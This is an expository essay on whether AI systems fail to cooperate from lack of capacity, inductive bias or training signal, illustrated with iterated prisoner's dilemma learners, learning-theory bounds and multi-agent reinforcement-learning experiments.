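# Capacity and inductive bias in how AI systems learn to cooperate

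## The difference between being able to cooperate and learning to

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for games that two players play repeatedly. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy takes almost nothing to store, only an opening move and the other player's last move. It also performs well. In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played each other hundreds of times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that tit-for-tat won both, the second time in a field of sixty-three programs written by people who had all seen the results of the first.

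A learning program that can represent tit-for-tat may still never learn it. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies a program that learns by a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of eight numbers. For each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, the table holds two estimates of what the program will earn in the long run, one if it cooperates next and one if it defects. The program makes the move with the higher estimate, apart from an occasional random move. After each round, it adjusts the estimate it acted on towards what it has just earned plus what it now expects to earn later. It trains by self-play, against a copy of itself with the same table.

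Anyone could set those eight numbers by hand so that the program plays tit-for-tat, but training cannot settle on that strategy because it is not a fixed point of the equation the program is meant to satisfy. Further play keeps changing the numbers until they produce some other strategy.

The question in this tiny example applies to any system that learns. A system that fails to cooperate may lack the capacity to do so, or it may have the capacity but have learnt to do something else. Making the system larger is a sensible response to a lack of capacity, but it may not help if training leads the system to a different behaviour.

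### Cooperation and the prisoner's dilemma

An agent behaves cooperatively when it chooses an action that leaves the others in an interaction better off than its alternatives would. Sometimes the agent loses nothing by doing so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives the example of passing on information that a teammate needs, which the sender still has afterwards. The harder cases are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high together at their customers' expense.

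Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define a social dilemma for groups of any size. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher reward than either mutual defection or cooperating alone among defectors. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, where exploiting cooperators yields more than joining them, fear, where defecting alongside defectors yields more than being exploited by them, or both. Because one reason is enough, the definition also covers some games in which defecting yields more only against certain partners.

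The prisoner's dilemma has both. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, studied the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. Suppose that the players score as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
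|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns one extra point either way, but lowers the other player's score by three. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

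In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet again and again, so that a move can answer earlier moves. Repetition alone does not rescue cooperation. If both players know that there will be exactly a hundred rounds, the last round is a single game and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in round ninety-nine can then affect round one hundred, so they should defect there too, and the argument runs back to the start. (Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play exactly a hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not defect throughout.)

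The argument fails if the players never know which round is the last. Let the game continue after each round with probability *p*, and let the other player use tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout earns on average

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*).

Defecting throughout earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is at least one third. At *p* = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 13. Discounting later points has the same mathematical effect as a chance that the game will end.

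Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, but it doesn't make cooperation the only reasonable outcome. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem by which equilibria exist with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all. So we can't predict much about where a given learner will end up just from knowing that a cooperative equilibrium exists.

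The same payoffs explain why the eight-number learner does not keep playing tit-for-tat. Suppose that both copies play it and one defects by accident. Its partner retaliates in the next round, while the copy that defected imitates its partner's earlier cooperation. The two then alternate, with one earning 4 while the other earns 0 and then the reverse. At *p* = 0.9, the partner can expect about 21 points from then on if it retaliates, but 30 if it forgives the defection and both return to cooperating. Forgiving earns more than retaliating whenever *p* is above one third. Below one third, retaliating earns more, but so does defecting on a cooperator in the first place. Only when *p* is exactly one third can a copy both retaliate against defection and cooperate with a cooperator without expecting to lose points by doing either.

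Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, a rule that chooses the next move from the previous round alone. There are sixteen such rules that don't involve chance, and Bertrand and colleagues list three that their learner can settle on. One always defects, and the other two are cooperative. Grim trigger cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. Pavlov cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, so it recovers from an accidental defection after one round of mutual defection. With the payoffs above, Pavlov can be stable if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before.

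### Terms for what a system can do and what it learns

*Capacity* is the range of behaviour a system could produce under some setting of its parameters, the numbers that training changes. The eight-number table has the capacity for all sixteen rules. A program with no memory of the last round has the capacity for two of them, always cooperating and always defecting.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner reach some solutions more readily than others that fit its experience equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this neutral use of "bias" to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that a learner always needs such a basis because the examples alone never determine which generalization to choose.

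*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the simple example of fitting a long polynomial, an equation in *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, to points on a straight line. Many wiggly curves pass through all the points, but with a penalty that grows with the power of *x*, the fitting procedure returns the straight line. The equation can still produce the wiggly curves, and the procedure would use one if the data required it. Wilson calls this a soft bias, in contrast to a restriction that removes the curves altogether.

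Whether a bias helps depends on the task. For example, a preference for simple rules does not guarantee cooperation, because always defecting is one of the simplest possible rules.

The *training signal* is the data and rewards that a learner receives, as distinct from how it generalises from them. In Harvest, one of the games that Hughes and colleagues built, the signal is the point each agent gets for every apple it picks. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain. Whether an agent learns to strip a patch or to leave some fruit on it depends on both the points and how the agent generalises from them.

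Two further terms describe the system after training. *Competence* is what it achieves when only skill is tested, and *disposition* is what it tends to do when it is able to do several things. A chess program that always finds the winning move in puzzles has the competence to win, but if it offers a draw in most real games, its disposition is to offer draws. The two are easy to confuse in cooperative tasks because either can cause poor results, but Yadav and colleagues devised a test that separates them.

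### Three possible bottlenecks

If a system lacks the capacity to cooperate, no setting of its parameters will make it do so, and a larger system or one with more memory should help. Researchers can test this explanation by searching for a single cooperative setting by any available means, such as writing it in by hand or training the system on examples of cooperation. Finding one rules the explanation out, while failing to find one is weaker evidence because the search may have missed it.

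Learners without memory do lack capacity. Bertrand and colleagues point out that much of the earlier theory dealt with such learners. They sometimes cooperate, but they can never punish a defector, so nothing deters a partner from exploiting them. One round of memory is enough to make punishment possible.

More capacity can also work against cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes results by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on players modelled as machines too small to follow a plan of cooperating until just before the final round and then defecting. With such players, frequent cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a game of fixed length. A bigger machine could count the rounds and defect at the end.

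When inductive bias is the bottleneck, some setting of the system's parameters would make it cooperate, but training seldom reaches it. The remedy is a different starting point, architecture or prior (the expectations a learner has before this training begins). An experimenter can test for this bottleneck by varying one of these while keeping the payoffs and the system's size fixed.

Suppose a program with the eight-number table starts off defecting in every situation, makes no random moves, and counts each round for 0.6 of the one before. Both copies defect and earn 1 per round, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection moves towards 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. What happens next depends on the starting estimate for cooperating in that same situation. If it is below 2.5, defecting always looks better and the program never tries anything else. If it is above 2.5, the estimate for defecting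 eventually falls below it and the program cooperates for the first time. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the program then learns Pavlov, given some further conditions on the starting numbers. A learner that is stuck in defection and one that ends up cooperating can therefore have the same table, learning rule and payoffs.

The remaining possibility is that the data or rewards do not favour cooperation, so a learner that follows them well will defect. Changing them should then help, even if the rest of the system stays the same. Tit-for-tat fails in the eight-number table for this reason. Once accidents happen, the rewards in self-play favour abandoning it, whatever numbers the table starts with.

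Hughes and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with groups of five agents controlled by neural networks. Agents that received points only for their own apples failed to reach good outcomes for the group, both in Harvest and in a second game, in which an agent has to leave the orchard and clean up waste before apples will grow. The researchers then gave agents a social preference, a term in the reward that depends on what others receive. Here the term penalized agents for earning less than the others, or for earning more. Cooperation improved in both games, although which penalty worked best depended on the game. Hughes and colleagues also report that naively rewarding every agent for the group's total works badly because of the lazy agent problem, in which an agent can collect the shared reward while others do the work.

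### Why the three are hard to separate

The new reward in the social preferences experiment made cooperation easier to learn as well as more attractive, which makes the result harder to interpret than it looks. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to timing. The damage from overpicking comes much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two, whereas the new reward penalises overpicking at about the time it happens. A learner better at linking acts to distant consequences might have needed a smaller change to the reward.

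In language models, whether the training text counts as signal or bias depends on the stage of training being considered. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then train it further for the behaviour they want. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases as the assumptions made before any observations. During pretraining, the model is observing the text, so the text is part of the signal. When the later training begins, that text has already shaped the parameters and serves as the prior that new rewards must shift. Two models of the same size and design, pretrained on different text, could therefore respond differently to identical rewards, and researchers could reasonably attribute the difference to either the data or the bias.

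Even within one stage of training, people build assumptions into data on purpose. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) classes adding rotated or enlarged copies of pictures to a training set as a form of inductive bias, since whoever adds them must already know that an object is still the same object when it turns.

The effect of model size is no easier to isolate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that deep networks are biased towards simple fits to their data, and that this bias strengthens as networks get bigger. This is a hypothesis, but Wilson also treats surplus parameters as one way to create a soft bias. Suppose a large model cooperates where a small one of the same design did not. The small model may have had no parameter setting that produces cooperation, or it may have had one that its training did not find. In the second case, the extra parameters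 changed which solutions the large model's training favoured. Deciding between these explanations requires searching the small model for a cooperative setting.

In a game, a player's reward depends on what the other player does, so a learner's starting behavior can determine which rewards it gets to learn from. A self-play learner that starts by defecting plays against a copy that also defects, and it earns one point a round. Mutual cooperation would earn it three, but a learner that never cooperates never receives that reward.

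## What learning theory says about size and bias

Universal approximation theorems are the main mathematical reason to expect that a large enough neural network has the capacity to cooperate. Mathematicians have proved many versions since the late 1980s. Under a typical version, for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs and any margin of error, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function over the whole set. A strategy for a repeated game is also a function, from the moves so far to the next move, so some network can play any strategy that looks back over a fixed number of rounds.

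The guarantee is only that such a network exists. It does not establish whether training will find the right parameters or how many examples that would take. A network that can represent the strategy can also represent many others that match it on every training example but differ on other inputs.

### Functions that networks can express but hardly learn

PARITY is a well-studied case in which a suitable network exists but training seldom produces it. The task is to report whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) recount how researchers first doubted that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could compute PARITY. Hahn had proved in 2020 that two simplified models of the transformer can't compute it for inputs of every length. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak found that layer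 normalisation, a routine step that rescales a network's internal values, makes it possible, but they failed to reach the solution by ordinary training.

Hahn and Rofin's explanation rests on average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would alter a function's answer, averaged over all strings of *n* bits. For PARITY it is *n*, because every change alters the answer. It is lower for two functions that transformers learn well. For MAJORITY, which tests whether ones outnumber zeros, it grows only as the square root of *n*, and for a function that copies the first bit it is 1.

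Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of its input, a tiny random change to its parameters will, on average, substantially change its answers on long inputs. The parameter settings that compute PARITY are therefore isolated, and most nearby settings compute something less sensitive. Training adjusts parameters in small steps that follow the local slope of the error, and that slope gives little help in finding an isolated setting. Making the transformer wider doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem applies whenever the width is more than twelve times the number of layers, and its one correction term shrinks as the width grows.

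Other changes do help. Recurrent networks, which read the string one bit at a time and update a running memory, learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings. A transformer is much more likely to learn it if it writes out intermediate steps, because, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains, this greatly reduces the sharpness that Hahn and Rofin describe. The same paper identifies multiplication and finding a median as tasks whose sensitivity also grows with length. PARITY is therefore a fairly clean example of inductive bias as the bottleneck, because the transformer has enough capacity and correct examples, and changing the architecture or working method removes most of the difficulty.

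The cooperative strategy Pavlov is a small PARITY function, since it cooperates exactly when the number of defections in the previous round was even. This parity involves only two bits, and transformers learn parities of a few bits well. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns long inputs, so it would matter for a strategy that depended on every move in a long history, which the familiar reciprocal strategies do not.

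### How little capacity reciprocity needs

A deterministic memory-one strategy consists of a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. There are 2 possible first moves and 2⁴ = 16 sets of replies, which makes 32 strategies. Five bits can identify any one of them.

Economists have also measured the size of a strategy by counting the internal states of a machine that plays it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats a player as a machine with a fixed set of these states. Each state prescribes a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. A machine that always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and so does a grim strategy that never forgives. A machine that punishes a defection for three rounds and then returns to cooperation needs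 at least four.

Reciprocity is tiny by either measure, but Rubinstein's main result is that even a very slight preference for smaller machines can destroy reciprocity. His players care first about their average score in an endless game. They prefer the machine with fewer states only when two machines would score the same, and they may change machines at any point in the game.

Suppose that both players start with tit-for-tat. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Either player can drop that state and get the same score with a smaller machine. But a machine with only a cooperating state can't retaliate, so the other player now gains by defecting. Rubinstein proves that no pair of machines can sustain full cooperation under these conditions. In his game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. In the pairs that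 can be sustained, either both players score 0 or their average scores add up to 2, as when they take turns exploiting each other. Full cooperation would give them a total of 4.

The result depends on players being free to change machines during play. If each player must choose a machine at the start and keep it, two machines can open by punishing each other and then cooperate from then on. Neither player can leave out the punishing state, because the opening uses it. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein analysed this kind of equilibrium in a 1988 paper, *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*.

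Rubinstein's players choose their machines by reasoning, but selection can produce a similar result. *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a simulation in which machines competed and the more successful ones produced the next generation. The machines defected often at first but came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the experimenters penalised machines for their size, but not when they penalised them for switching often between states. Both penalties are biases towards simplicity, in different senses, but only the size penalty counted against a machine for keeping a punishment it was not using.

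### Why a longer memory needs a stronger bias

A player who remembers more rounds can distinguish more histories, and each extra history doubles the number of possible response rules. With *n* rounds of memory, there are 4ⁿ histories and 2^(4ⁿ) rules, not counting the opening moves.

| Rounds remembered | Histories | Response rules | Rules that fit a run of unbroken cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
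| 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last column applies to a learner that watches two tit-for-tat players cooperate and tries to work out their rule. Once the game is under way, the only history that occurs is the one in which both players have cooperated, so watching it rules out only half of the candidate rules. With one round of memory, eight remain, including always cooperating, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov. With three rounds, more than nine billion billion remain. More capacity doesn't make the right rule harder to represent, but it greatly increases the number of wrong rules that fit what the learner has seen.

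We can calculate how much a good bias helps in this situation. Suppose a teacher follows one fixed rule and the learner receives *m* independent examples, each a history and the teacher's reply. A rule's error is the chance that it gives the wrong reply to a new history from the same source. A rule with error above ε agrees with all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) adds this bound up over every candidate rule, which limits the chance that any rule with error above ε agrees with all the examples.

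That sum treats all rules alike. A bias enters when some rules get a larger share of the permitted risk. Let δ be the total chance of failure that we are prepared to accept, and give each rule *h* the share *P*(*h*) × δ, where the weights *P*(*h*) add up to no more than one and are fixed before any examples arrive. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) divides the risk in this way for rules that may make some mistakes on the examples. For a rule that makes none, setting e^(−ε*m*) equal to the rule's share gives an Occam bound:

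error ≤ (ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / *m*.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every rule *h* that fits all *m* examples.

Let the permitted error and δ both be 0.05. If the learner gives each of the 32 memory-one strategies the same weight, *P*(*h*) is 1/32 and the numerator is about 3.47 + 3.00. Dividing by 0.05 shows that 130 examples are enough. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as it might be for a rule that takes a hundred bits to write down, about 1,450 examples are enough. Weights and short descriptions are closely linked, since, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, having few candidate rules is equivalent to being able to name each of them briefly.

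The number of rules the learner could represent does not appear in the formula and matters only if the learner spreads its weight evenly over them. By this bound, a learner with no preferences would need 948 examples with three rounds of memory and about 14.5 million with ten. If the ten-round learner instead gives tit-for-tat a weight of 1/32 and divides the rest among its other rules, 130 examples are again enough for tit-for-tat. The extra memory does not increase the number of examples needed as long as the bias favours the right rule.

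The guarantee holds whether or not the weights are true in any sense. McAllester (2003) stresses this in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* about a related bound that allows for mistakes on the training examples. If the favoured rules fit badly, the guarantee remains valid but becomes weak. Under his bound, keeping the true error within 0.05 of the observed error takes about 1,300 examples for a rule with a weight of 1/32, ten times as many as when the rule fits perfectly.

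These numbers are sufficient, but a learner may well succeed with fewer examples. If a learner needs more than 130 examples of tit-for-tat, the cause may be a bias towards other rules, or training that fails to find a rule that fits, rather than a lack of capacity.

The bound also concerns imitation. Successive rounds of one game aren't independent examples, and the error is measured only on histories that the teacher tends to meet. If 1 in 100 of the examples follows a defection, a learner that always cooperates is wrong at most 1% of the time, well within the permitted 5%, but any opponent that defects can exploit it. There is about a 27% chance that none of 130 such examples follows a defection. The bound also doesn't apply when the opponent is learning too, as in the self-play that drives Q-learners away from tit-for-tat, because the histories and the best reply to them then change as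 the learner changes.

### No free lunch, and why learning works anyway

The Occam bound gives a stronger guarantee when the learner's bias suits the problem, but it doesn't show how to choose that bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make this limit precise. A learner with three rounds of memory, for example, has 64 possible histories to reply to. If it has seen the correct reply to 40 of them, there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to fill in the other 24. Exactly half of these prescribe cooperation after any given unseen history. If all of them are equally likely, every method of guessing the unseen replies is right half the time on average, whether it favours simple or complicated rules, kind or hostile ones.

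Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, accept the theorem but reject the assumption that all problems are equally likely. They measure a dataset's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all possible datasets are about as complex as their length allows, so weighting them equally means averaging over something close to noise, whereas real datasets compress well. They argue that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns, and that this match explains why one kind of network can learn so many different tasks.

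In one experiment, they turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network performed well even though it was designed for images whose neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of these. In another, they used untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters to generate strings of ten binary digits. The models produced repetitive strings far more often than expected by chance, so part of the bias towards simplicity must come from the architecture and how its parameters are initially set. Pretrained GPT-2 models had a stronger bias, so training on text adds to it.

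This is a good answer to the claim that every task needs a specially designed learner, but it doesn't settle what a general learner will do in a social dilemma. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states. After an accidental defection, two grim-trigger players end up defecting permanently, while two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. A preference for short programs gives little reason to expect either strategy over the other, or over always defecting, which is shorter.

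Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that capacity alone can't explain what a network learns. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new pictures, the same rate as guessing. Networks with the same capacity and training settings generalise well from the true labels, so the difference comes from the data.

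Many researchers took this as a sign that learning theory could not explain deep networks. Wilson replies that older theory does explain it, if one uses bounds that give each rule a weight rather than bounds that penalise everything a model could fit. His polynomial with a growing penalty on high powers behaves the same way, since it can also fit pure noise. He also cites a calculation by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of parameters, which guarantees with at least 95% probability that the network misclassifies no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A bound that counted everything the network could represent would give no useful guarantee.

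### When size changes the bias

Making a network larger seems to change its inductive bias as well as its capacity. Wilson reports that trained networks with more parameters can take up less memory when compressed than those with fewer.

Double descent is consistent with this. As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises, then falls again. In Wilson's account, the rise ends at about the size where the network can fit its training data exactly. Beyond that point, many parameter settings fit equally well, and those that correspond to simple solutions occupy a growing share of the space, which makes them easier to find with almost any search method. Wilson cites experiments in which Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until the training error was low. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. However, he calls it an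 open question why larger networks have the stronger bias.

Goldblum and colleagues used number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas to test the effect of size in language models. All the versions of GPT-3, a family of models from 2020, gave lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave the simple sequences higher probability than much smaller versions did. But larger versions had also learnt more from their training text, so the comparison can't separate the direct effect of size from the effect of better learning.

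A stronger preference for simplicity could also work against cooperation, as it did for Rubinstein's machines. But his measure of simplicity counts states, while Wilson's concerns how far a trained network can be compressed, and a network might well keep an unused threat and still compress almost as far. It is therefore uncertain whether the preference would help or hurt cooperation. Size doesn't correct every bias either, since Hahn and Rofin's theorem about PARITY still applies when a transformer is made wider.

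The other complication is that networks can learn from data much of what people usually credit to architecture. Designers build convolutional networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Vision transformers have no such constraint, but Wilson cites a finding by Gruver and colleagues that, after training, they can respect this symmetry more closely than convolutional networks do. He attributes this to a general preference for compression, which the symmetry makes possible. Even a mild bias of this kind is enough for a network to learn the symmetry when the pictures contain it.

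*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the way data shape a network's internal structure is central to how it will behave in new situations. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how much data and architecture each contribute. But it does use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to explain how the amount of data can reverse a learner's preference.

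Imagine two solutions to the same task. One is simple and slightly inaccurate, and the other is complex and accurate. Let *a* be the extra average loss of the simple solution on each example, and let *b* be the extra complexity of the accurate one, measured by how tightly the data must pin down its parameters. For a learner that weighs solutions by Bayes' rule, the disadvantage of the simple solution grows as *a* × *n* with the number of examples *n*, while its advantage grows only as *b* × ln *n*. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as

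*n* / ln *n* < *b* / *a*.

Suppose the simple solution is to cooperate with everyone, which fits nearly all the examples, and the accurate one is to cooperate but retaliate against defectors. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 10, the learner favours unconditional cooperation up to about 9,100 examples and reciprocity after that, even though its capacity and prior haven't changed. Ordinary network training isn't Bayesian inference, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers did something similar. They first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that fitted the training data better but had memorised its examples.

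## When simulated agents learn to cooperate and when they defect

When two learners train against each other, each one's best move keeps changing as the other learns. Bertrand and colleagues study Q-learners small enough that we can follow these changes round by round.

### How two defectors can learn to cooperate

Write Q(DD, C) for the program's estimate of what it will earn in the long run if it cooperates after a round in which both players defected. The other seven entries in its table follow the same pattern, with the program's own previous move listed first. After each round, the program changes only the entry it acted on:

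new Q(*s*, *a*) = old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × best Q(*s*′) − old Q(*s*, *a*)].

Here *s* is the outcome of the previous round, *a* is the program's move, *r* is what it earned, and *s*′ is the resulting outcome. "Best Q(*s*′)" is the higher of the two estimates for *s*′. The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount γ sets how much each round counts compared with the one before.

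A table is a fixed point if the bracketed term averages zero for every entry while both copies follow the table. Tit-for-tat does not meet this condition.

Pavlov meets it only if the future counts for enough. Suppose that your partner plays Pavlov and that you both cooperated in the last round. If you defect, you earn 4, but the two of you have now made different moves, so you both defect in the next round and earn 1 before returning to cooperation. If you keep cooperating, you earn 3 and 3. Cooperating is better when 3 + 3γ is greater than 4 + γ, which means that γ must be above (4 − 3)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. (One sentence in the paper prints this fraction with a different numerator, which would put the threshold at an impossible 1.5. The derivations in its appendix give 0.5.)

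Now let γ be 0.6 and α be 0.1, with no random moves, and start both copies after a round of mutual defection with these estimates:

| Previous round | If it cooperates next | If it defects next |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

Suppose that defecting also has the higher estimate after the two unequal outcomes, so the program begins by always defecting. In the first round it earns 1, and the estimated value of later rounds is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The total of 3.4 is less than the previous estimate of 4, so Q(DD, D) drops to 3.94. It keeps falling towards 2.5, the true value of permanent mutual defection, and is below 3 after 27 rounds. Cooperating now has the higher estimate, so both copies cooperate in round 28.

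They do not carry on cooperating. After mutual cooperation the estimate for defecting is still 6, against 5 for cooperating, so both defect in round 29. They cooperate again in round 30 and defect again in round 31. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy lose-shift. While it lasts, Q(CC, D) falls towards the value *x* of defecting once and then alternating for ever, which satisfies

*x* = 1 + 0.6 × (3 + 0.6*x*), so *x* = 4.375.

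It falls below 5 after five of these defections, in round 37. Both copies have then reached Pavlov, and they cooperate in every round from round 38 onwards. Q(CC, C) climbs towards 7.5, so they don't go back to defecting.

Changing one starting number can prevent this. If Q(DD, C) starts at 2 instead of 3, it is below 2.5 and the copies defect forever. If Q(CC, C) starts at 4 instead of 5, they reach lose-shift and stay there, averaging 2 points a round.

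The example also shows how little self-play can test. Without random moves, two copies of one program always make the same move, so they never reach an outcome where one cooperates and the other defects. Pavlov punishes by defecting after such an outcome, and that rule comes directly from the starting numbers. If those numbers had favoured cooperation after unequal moves, the same 37 rounds would have produced a program that always cooperates. It would score just as well against its copy, but any defector could exploit it.

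### Random moves, neural networks and other partners

Real learners make random moves because they need to try different actions. Bertrand and colleagues prove that when such moves are rare enough and the step size is small enough, a program with a suitable starting point still moves away from permanent defection with high probability. However, the outcome the theorem guarantees is either Pavlov or lose-shift, and lose-shift cooperates only half the time.

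They also ran the program 100 times for each combination of step size and random-move rate, with 2,000 rounds in each run and a favourable start. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely. When a fifth of moves were random, no run reached cooperation.

These experiments used a mild dilemma. Each player got 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 3.8 and left the cooperator with 1.8. Defecting therefore gained only 0.2 a round, and Pavlov could be stable with a discount as low as 0.125. Pavlov is much harder to sustain with the payoffs in the worked example. For those payoffs and a discount of 0.6, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that Pavlov stops being a fixed point once more than about 3.5% of moves are random.

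A neural network has no table to fill in, so the researchers set its starting point by training a small network against an opponent that moved at random. They then had it play itself while the share of its moves made at random fell from 50% to 1%. In the five runs they show, the network began by defecting in every situation and was playing Pavlov after about 6,000 updates.

Random opponents help because they cooperate half the time, which leaves the program with estimates that are far too high for a game between two defectors. With the payoffs and discount of the worked example, the table that this training approaches would have 6.25 in every entry for defecting and 5.25 in every entry for cooperating. The program therefore starts out defecting. Its estimate for defecting then falls towards 2.5, and once it drops below 5.25, the program tries cooperating. If we follow the update rule from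 there without random moves, the copies again reach Pavlov, so earlier experience with a partner who sometimes cooperated has the same effect as the hand-picked numbers.

The proofs depend on self-play, but Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which two separate Q-learners still cooperated most of the time. Those learners kept switching strategies, although on average they mostly played Pavlov.

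### Training with a mixture of partners

Another line of research tries to produce cooperation by having each agent account for how its partner learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its own behaviour will change its partner's next update, then adjusts itself to steer that update. It has to assume a particular learning rule for its partner, and that assumption is wrong if the partner is also a LOLA agent. Instead of calculating this effect, later methods let a slow learner play through many updates of a fast one and discover by trial and error how to influence it. Researchers have since tried these methods, known as opponent shaping, on language models.

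Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that none of this machinery is necessary if agents train with a sufficiently varied set of partners. Their agents were small recurrent networks that could use the full history of a game, and they played iterated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player, whose five probabilities of cooperating (one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round) the researchers drew at random. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

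The researchers tried two training methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent adjusts its parameters towards higher rewards. In the second, which they devised, a network learns to predict how games unfold, simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible move, and shifts its choices towards the moves that turn out better. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs with different random seeds.

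Both kinds of agent defected when the researchers removed the fixed players and left only learning agents. They also defected when the fixed players stayed but each agent received a description of its partner at the start of the game. A lack of capacity does not easily explain the second result, since the agents had at least as much information as before and did worse.

The first comparison is slightly harder to interpret for the prediction-based method because two things changed at once, and either could have contributed to the defection. Its networks normally began with 200,000 recorded games between random memory-one players, but when the researchers removed the fixed players, they also replaced these recordings with purely random moves. The A2C agents never used such recordings, and they also defected without the fixed players.

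Weis and colleagues explain the results by building up to cooperation in stages. They first trained an agent only against the random memory-one players. It learnt to identify during a game what sort of partner it had and switch to the best reply. This is in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour adapts to what has happened so far while its parameters stay the same.

An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player of the iterated prisoner's dilemma can choose its replies so that its partner does best by cooperating, but the player still scores higher than the partner. In the version that Weis and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a defector gets 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1. If an extorter gets its partner to cooperate in every round but defects in one round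 out of five, the extorter averages 1.2 per round and the partner averages 0.6. The partner does worse than it would under mutual cooperation, but better than under mutual defection.

The researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learnt to extort it. With the prediction-based method the extorter averaged about 0.9 a round, and with A2C about 1.25, which is more than mutual cooperation pays. (The A2C agent's play was irregular, and it may have found a quirk of its particular victim instead of a general way to extort.)

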